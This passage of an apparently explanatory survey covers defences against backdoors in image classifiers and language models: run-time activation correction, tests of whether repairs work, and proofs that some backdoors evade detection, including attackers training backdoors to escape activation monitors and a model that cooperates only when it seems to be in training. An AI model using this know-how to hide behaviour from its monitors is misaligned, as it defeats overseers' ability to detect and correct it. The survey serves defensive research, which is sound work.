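The gains in helpfulness are measured against the backdoored model, which the attack had often damaged, so they are less impressive than they look. One model in the BEEAR tests scored 3.62 before the repair and 4.23 afterwards, but its base model can reach 6.37. CROW reduced the helpfulness of a Mistral model from 5.18 to 4.54.

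Each row comes from a different set of backdoors, so the rows are not a ranking. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran over 3,000 experiments with 16 of the methods. It found that their effectiveness varied substantially with the experimental setup, much as CROW's did when Li's team retested it.

### Correcting activations at run time

A car that suspects a trigger on a road sign still has to decide what the sign means. FIRE therefore tries to recover the correct answer from a triggered input without changing the model. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, estimate the shift b that the trigger causes in a layer's activations and subtract it:

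h′ = h − αb,

usually with α = 1. If a trigger moves a truck from (2, 1) to (2, 5) and the estimated shift is (0.2, 3.8), the corrected activations are (1.8, 1.2), close to where they started. The later layers then process them as usual.

The estimate combines two differences. The first is between the average activations of flagged images and those of about 100 clean images. The second is between flagged images and their blurred or recoloured copies, because blurring and recolouring tend to damage the trigger more than the rest of the picture. FIRE updates both differences with every flagged image.

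The best place to make the correction depends on the attack. With known triggers on CIFAR-10, correcting a blended pattern at the first of five points in the network gave the right label for 93.0% of triggered images, compared with 50.6% at the last point. For a trigger that varies with the image, correction gave the right label for 2.7% at the first point and 88.1% at the last. Ahlers and colleagues conclude that the correction should come as soon as the network represents the trigger consistently, before later layers discard the original content. That point can be earlier than the layer where detection works best.

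In the realistic case, where FIRE is not given the trigger, its accuracy on BadNets images was 22.6% for the first flagged image and 86.2% for the tenth. Accuracy was 5.3% without a defence, and the network's accuracy on clean images was 91.9%. Each correction took about 14 milliseconds. ZIP, a competing defence that cleans the image itself, took 1.4 seconds and reached 27.2% accuracy. By the tenth image, FIRE did better than ZIP in all 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, although its accuracy was still below 50% in two of them.

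FIRE relies on another detector to flag inputs, and these results assume that every flagged image has a trigger. If only one flagged image in ten has one and the rest look like ordinary clean images, the first difference is only a tenth of the trigger's true shift. Corrections could also harm clean images, because FIRE tries the layers in order and returns the first prediction that differs from the original, which is wrong whenever the original was correct. Since triggers are probably rare, the quality of the detector matters at least as much as that of the correction.

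Language models allow similar interventions, and Mahmoud and colleagues weakened several backdoors by subtracting a single sparse-autoencoder feature. Finding the right direction is difficult without triggered prompts. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, propose comparing more benign settings with more poisoned ones, even if the backdoor affects both. Suppose one prompt's activations are 0.8g + 0.2p and another's are 0.5g + 0.5p, where g is the benign part and p the poisoned part. Their difference is 0.3(g − p), which points away from the backdoor although neither prompt was clean. The method uses such differences to steer the model as it writes, with no additional model or dataset. They report that it works against several recent attacks.

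### Checking that the backdoor is gone

The usual test of a repair is to try the known trigger again. A low attack success rate shows that this trigger no longer works well. But a variant of it, or a second trigger that nobody has found, may still activate the behaviour, or the behaviour may return after further training.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether image classifiers keep part of a backdoor after repair. They repaired backdoored models with five methods, all of which achieved very low attack success rates. They then trained the models briefly on a small set of images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor returned quickly, with average attack success rates of about 82% in models repaired with adversarial neuron pruning and 85% in those repaired with another leading method.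 Models that had never had a backdoor did not learn one from the same training, so the repaired models must have kept part of theirs. The team could also reactivate the backdoors by altering the triggered images, without changing the models' weights.

One repair, which used images with the real trigger and correct labels, withstood the additional training. The narrowest kind of repair was therefore also the most thorough in this test, though a variant of the trigger might have given a different result, since the test and the repair used the same one. The team found that this repair moved the weights further from the backdoored model than the others did. They then developed a fine-tuning method that encourages such movement, and models repaired with it kept low attack success rates in various settings.

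Checking a repaired model's internal activations can add evidence about whether the backdoor is gone. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes a backdoor existence coefficient, which measures how similar the activations of neurons identified as backdoor-related are in the repaired and backdoored models, normalised and averaged across layers. A high value means that much of the backdoor's internal effect survives, even if the model's output looks safe.

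Li's team compared activations before and after pruning. In the last layers of the repaired models, activations for harmful requests with a trigger were close to those for other harmful requests, which is consistent with the model refusing them again. But in the middle layers they still differed from activations for requests without a trigger, so the trigger still affected the computation. This doesn't prove that a backdoor remains, since a strange string can also change a clean model's activations without changing its behaviour. A more direct test would add the old trigger's direction to the repaired model's activations. If the bad behaviour returned, the later layers could still produce it, and another trigger might elicit it.

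These checks need triggered inputs, which a defender who repaired a model as a precaution doesn't have. Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, suggest one that does not. They found that models with a backdoor learn a new one more easily than clean models do. Their check invents some triggers and measures the loss of the suspect and of a clean model on examples that use them. It raises an alarm if

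loss(clean) − loss(suspect) > τ.

A defender could run this check before and after a repair to see whether the difference disappears. It requires a comparable clean model and a sensible threshold τ. It might also raise false alarms about models with a legitimate watermark. Some watermarks are secret triggers that a developer plants to prove ownership, and Rachapudi and colleagues point out that these use the same mechanism as a backdoor.

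## Whether every backdoor can be detected from inside the model

The case for monitoring a model's internals can sound like a proof. A backdoor changes the output, the model computes its output from activations, and so the backdoor must show in the activations. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises:

1. A trigger that changes the output also changes the activations.
2. The change differs from the ordinary variation between inputs.
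3. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can find the difference with a feasible amount of computation.
4. The difference remains when the attacker expects the monitor.

Logic guarantees only that the activations change. The rest needs separate evidence, and some of the evidence is against it.

### What is certain

Let h be everything in a layer that the rest of the network, g, uses, so that the output is g(h). For a language model that samples its words, the output means the probabilities it samples from. If h is the same with and without the trigger, the output is the same too. A trigger that changes the output must therefore change h in every layer, whatever the attacker does. The data processing inequality is the equivalent argument in terms of information.

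Determinism means that a trigger must change the model's activations to change its output, but it sets no lower limit on the size of that change. Suppose an activation varies between −5 and 5 on ordinary inputs and the trigger raises it by 0.001. If later layers respond to the third decimal place, this shift can decide the output. The defender also sees only one version of each request, with no untriggered copy for comparison. A monitor can therefore detect the backdoor only if triggered requests look different from other people's requests, and determinism does not ensure that they do.

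### Triggers that look like ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj and colleagues at MIT created a backdoor by pasting hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained on these images leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The labels were all correct, and a real photograph could show a cat in a hat. The team also found that adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", although nobody had planted that trigger.

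A monitor can detect a hat in the model's activations, but this doesn't show whether the hat is a backdoor trigger. That depends on how the association between the hat and the model's output got into the training data, which the activations do not record. *EX-RAY* (2021) describes separating planted backdoors from natural ones as an open problem. Trigger size is not enough to distinguish them, because natural triggers can be small and planted ones can be as large as any object.

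Every defence therefore has to assume something about the attack or the data, as Neural Cleanse does about the size of the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the ISPL defence assumes that training on poisoned examples does not help a model classify clean ones, but a clean-label attack can break this assumption. They also note that some certified defences assume that every feature the model needs appears in more examples than the attacker can poison, although many useful features in real datasets are rare.

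Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let g(k) be the average score that models give to the labels of examples with some feature when exactly k of the training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

Adding one more photograph of a rare dog breed teaches a model much more than adding one more picture with some sky in it. A working backdoor must be strong at some number of poisoned examples k, because g is low when none of them are present and high when all of them are. If a natural feature with the same number of examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and there would be no basis for a defence to flag the planted one instead.

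To measure strength without knowing the feature, the team trained 100,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. From the results they estimated a weight w(z, j) for every pair of examples, which is how much training on example j raises the score for example z. The strength of a feature shared by a group G is then roughly the average, over all z in G, of

(mean of w(z, j) for j in G) − (mean of w(z, j) for j outside G).

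If poisoned images raise one another's scores by 0.05 on average and other images raise them by 0.01, the group's strength is the difference, 0.04. A group of ordinary cat images with corresponding figures of 0.02 and 0.01 has a strength of 0.01. The defender looks for the group with the highest strength. An exact search would take too long, so the team ran a quick approximate search many times and usually deleted the 10% of images that the search selected most often.

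They tested eight attacks, four of which used correct labels. In one of the other four, 1.5% of the images were poisoned, and the network classified only 19.9% of triggered images correctly. This rose to 85.1% after the team's cleaning and retraining and 86.2% after ISPL, but only 20.2% after SPECTRE, which had done so well in the tests by Qi and colleagues. Across all eight attacks, the team's method gave at least 83% accuracy on triggered images and lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

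One attack that poisoned 5% of the training data at first violated the assumption. A random half of the data still contained about 1,250 poisoned images, so one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The team fixed this by training on random subsets containing 30% of the data. They could identify the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender wouldn't know this and would have to try several subset sizes.

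The method distinguishes a trigger from other features by how training examples affect one another, without using activations. It needs the training set and far more computation than most defenders have. It also deletes a fixed share of the data, whether or not it is poisoned.

### Hidden from queries, or hidden in the weights

Even when a difference exists, finding it may take too much computation. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a bank could detect a backdoor in a loan application classifier that it pays a company to train. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

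The answer depends on what the bank may examine. A backdoor is undetectable under queries if nobody who can only send inputs and read the answers can tell the model from an honest one. It is undetectable with full weights if this remains true for someone who has the complete model. In both cases "nobody" means no algorithm whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The proofs also rest on problems that cryptographers believe to be hard but have not proved to be:

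| Models covered | Assumed to be hard | Undetectable |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | Inverting some function that is easy to compute (a one-way function) | Under queries |
| One hidden layer of random cosine features | Finding short vectors in lattices | With full weights and training data |
| One hidden layer of random ReLU units | Finding a planted cluster of connections in a random graph (planted clique) | With full weights and training data |

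The construction that works for any classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless its input contains a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even someone who reads the weights cannot feasibly find a single input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, which is a stronger guarantee than undetectability under queries.

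A backdoor with this property is unelicitable, meaning nobody without the key can provoke the behaviour. This defeats every defence that has to find a working trigger or a substitute for it, including Neural Cleanse and adversarial training, even if testers search for years.

The backdoor may still be detectable from inside the model. The construction is not designed to hide the signature check, so an auditor who reads the weights might notice it. When the attacker sends a valid signature, the check has to accept it somewhere inside the network, and a monitor that reads the result would catch every use of the backdoor. An unelicitable backdoor is therefore a reason to monitor activations, provided the defender can work out which part of the network to watch.

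Two of the constructions are undetectable even to an auditor who inspects the weights, but only in simple networks whose first layer stays random. The company runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. To tell the resulting model from an honest one, the auditor would have to solve one of the hard problems in the table, so spectral methods such as those of Tran and colleagues must fail. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, since practitioners normally train all the layers of a network.

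### A detector that receives the triggered input

An auditor of one of these models has no triggered input to examine. A monitor that runs while the model is in use does receive one, which might make its task easier, although it isn't told that the input contains the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) turns the monitor's situation into a game involving a class of functions that output 0 or 1.

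1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses an ordinary function f from the class and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability one half, and has to tell which.

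The defender sees the function's complete description and can draw more random inputs. The trigger must be random, because if the attacker could choose it, the original and backdoored functions could be mirror images of each other, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computation, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max( 1/2, 1 − Θ(d·ε) ),

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "answer 1 if x is greater than t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but no such rule answers 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one.

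The winning method learns a new function from random inputs labelled by the suspect function, then checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. It repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. If triggers are rare, most samples contain none of the altered inputs, so the new functions behave like f. When d = 10 and ε is one in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and the proof limits the chance of error to about 3 × 10 / 200,000, or 0.015%.

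In a richer class, the samples no longer determine what a normal function would do on the trigger. If d is a billion, the guarantee holds only for triggers much rarer than one in a billion. Large neural networks can fit arbitrary labels on a great many inputs, so the theorem guarantees little for them.

The method can also take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class. But for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, no fast defence does noticeably better than random guessing. This second result assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that no feasible test can distinguish two scrambled programs that behave the same way.

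In the attack behind this result, f* differs from f on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. Suppose that n is 100 and that a million bits are enough to describe any circuit in the class. The VC dimension d is then at most a million, and d·ε is at most about 10⁻²⁴. A defender with unlimited time would almost never be wrong, but one with an ordinary computer would do little better than guessing, even if given the trigger and the value of every gate in the circuit. The theorem therefore covers activation monitors too, although Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce this particular construction.

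### Reading the computation

For some classes of functions, a defence can detect backdoors just by examining how the function computes its answer. A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues detect backdoors in such trees by counting these checks, and they prove that this works when inputs are uniformly random.

Suppose decision trees have at most 1,000 leaves and a backdoor may change the output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 2⁻²⁰, so the chance that it reaches any leaf at depth 20 or more is at most 1,000 / 2²⁰, or about 0.1%. If the trigger reaches a leaf at depth a in the original tree and one at depth b in the backdoored tree, the trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves. That is at least one input in 2^(a+b), so a + b must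 be at least 40. Since the trigger is random, a is almost always less than 20, which makes b greater than 20. A monitor that flags every input reaching depth 20 or more therefore has a false positive rate of at most about 0.1% and misses at most about 0.1% of triggers. It needs no clean examples and takes no longer than running the tree.

The obvious extension to circuits is to flag an input when some gate receives an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a counterexample, which with four inputs is

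f = x₄x₃ and f* = ((x₁ ∨ x₄x₂)x₂ ∨ x₄x₃)x₃,

where writing two terms side by side means "and", and ∨ means "or". Multiplying out f* gives x₁x₂x₃ ∨ x₄x₃, so the two formulas disagree only when the first three inputs are 1 and the last is 0.

A longer version of f*, with 21 inputs, still has a single trigger. In the multiplied-out form, one part of the formula equals 1 on the trigger and on only about one random input in a million, and a monitor could watch that part. In the nested form, every gate receives each combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no event at a single gate is rare.

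Looking at all the gates together doesn't help a monitor that scores rarity either. Together the gates receive all 21 inputs, so each setting of the inputs produces a different pattern, and if all settings are equally likely, every pattern is equally rare. Rewriting the formula first might expose the trigger. This suggests that a monitor for neural networks may need to analyse what the network computes, not just measure how unusual its activations are.

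### Proofs for deeper networks

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends undetectability from a single hidden layer to any number of layers. The result requires that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into m numbers, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs are whole numbers.

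This backdoor leaves the output almost unchanged. Suppose that a unit in the first layer computes 3x₁ − x₂ − 2x₃. The inputs (5, 2, 1) and (6, 3, 2) both give 11, so adding (1, 1, 1) to the input does not change the unit's value. The attacker knows an addition that has almost no effect on any unit in the first layer, and can therefore change any input while barely changing how the model processes it. The argument from determinism does not apply to this attack, because the output hardly changes. The activations from the first layer onwards hardly change either, so a monitor that reads them has almost nothing to detect.

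Honest models of this type contain such additions too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody can find them in a feasible time, and the attacker's only advantage is knowing one. An auditor with unlimited computing power could find one by exhaustive search, but the same search would succeed on an honest model, so it would not prove that the model was backdoored. A backdoored model of this type therefore differs from an honest one mostly in what the attacker knows about it.

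The guarantee against auditors with unlimited computing power is only approximate. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the rate at which a test flags backdoored models can exceed its rate for honest ones by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the first layer's input and m the size of its output. If the first layer compresses its input a hundredfold, this limit is 0.1, so a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models could flag up to 15% of backdoored ones. Such a test gives poor evidence about a single model, but cryptographers normally require a far smaller margin.

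They also criticise the earlier cosine construction because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the model at least as well as the attacker's do. This makes the backdoor hard to detect but of little use. Other researchers have used obfuscation to hide backdoors in some language models, but in that work even the models without backdoors have to contain obfuscated circuits.

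In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) make a claim closer to practice, about the kinds of pre-trained image classifiers people download. They assume that Sparse PCA is hard, meaning that it is hard to notice when a set of random vectors varies slightly more in one unknown direction that involves only a few coordinates. On CIFAR-10, their backdoors worked on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 is no better than guessing.

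Choudhary and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from a clean classifier with random noise added to some of its weights. They chose this comparison because nobody can describe the distribution of weights that honest training produces. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which presents another attack on modern networks, gives the same reason for lacking a full proof. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a sound detector must not reject the noisy classifier, because that classifier does the same job as the original and has no backdoor. A cautious buyer could still refuse any model whose weights appear to have added noise, and the theorem does not rule out a test for that. The theorem also does not cover a monitor that observes the trigger in use.

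### Attackers who expect the monitor

Petrowitsch and colleagues note that an attacker who anticipates an activation-based defence can train a model to evade it. It remains unclear what the attacker must give up to do so.

In some tests, hiding a backdoor made it less reliable. The backdoor trained to escape activation-matched fine-tuning worked less often the better it hid, and Qi and colleagues' blended trigger became somewhat less successful as they reduced its separation from clean images. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests, accuracy on clean images fell instead, by between 1.5 and 8.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10. But Khilar trained backdoors to escape a detector that reads weights, with no loss of reliability or accuracy.

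An unreliable backdoor gives a monitor more chances. Suppose that it works with probability r on each attempt, that the monitor flags each attempt with probability c, and that the operator shuts the attacker out after the first alarm. If these events are independent, the attacker succeeds before being caught with probability

r(1 − c) / ( c + r(1 − c) ).

With c = 0.3, this is 70% for a backdoor that always works, 54% for one that works half the time and 19% for one that works a tenth of the time. So even a mediocre monitor helps if evading it makes the backdoor unreliable. The benefit shrinks if the attacker has a copy of the model, as anyone who published it would, because they can test prompts in private until they find one that works and then send only that one.

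### What the defender can change

The impossibility proofs apply to particular constructions that most real attackers could not use. Hiding a backdoor in the weights requires control over the random numbers or the finished weights, and an attacker who only adds poisoned examples to a dataset controls neither. However, real attackers can choose their own triggers, while the positive results of Christiano and colleagues depend on a random trigger.

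A backdoor may also have to survive further training by the user. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network so that training by gradient descent never changes it, whatever the training data. This would protect a backdoor from fine-tuning, but a user who saw that fine-tuning had no effect at all should become suspicious. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their backdoors that can't be detected by inspecting the weights could also be made to survive further training.

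A record of the training can help more than any test of the finished model. In the obfuscated circuit described by Christiano and colleagues, a defender who had the original key from its construction could easily detect the trigger. They study backdoors partly because a backdoored model resembles one that learns, without any attacker, to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. The developer of such a model could examine the whole training process, which may be enough to detect this behaviour even if the model's workings are obscure.

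When a customer pays a company to train a model, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the company prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof has to cover the random numbers, because their own attack follows the procedure in everything except how it chooses them. The customer could supply these numbers, or several parties could generate them jointly. Such proofs take the company considerably more work than the training itself, and they are much harder to apply when the customer relies on the company to choose the procedure.

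A defender with a trusted base model can reject a modified version for unexplained changes to its weights without knowing what the changes do. Subtracting the original weights from one of Choudhary and colleagues' classifiers would leave the added noise, with or without a hidden pattern in it. Finding the pattern would still be a Sparse PCA problem, so the comparison would not reveal the backdoor. But ordinary fine-tuning should not leave pure noise, so the defender would have grounds to reject the model.

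A defender can also weaken a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose averaging the model's answers over many copies of an input with random noise added. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the triggered and untriggered versions get nearly the same answer. This works whatever is in the weights, so the hardness results don't rule it out. However, the defender has to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are, and more noise makes the answers worse. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change.
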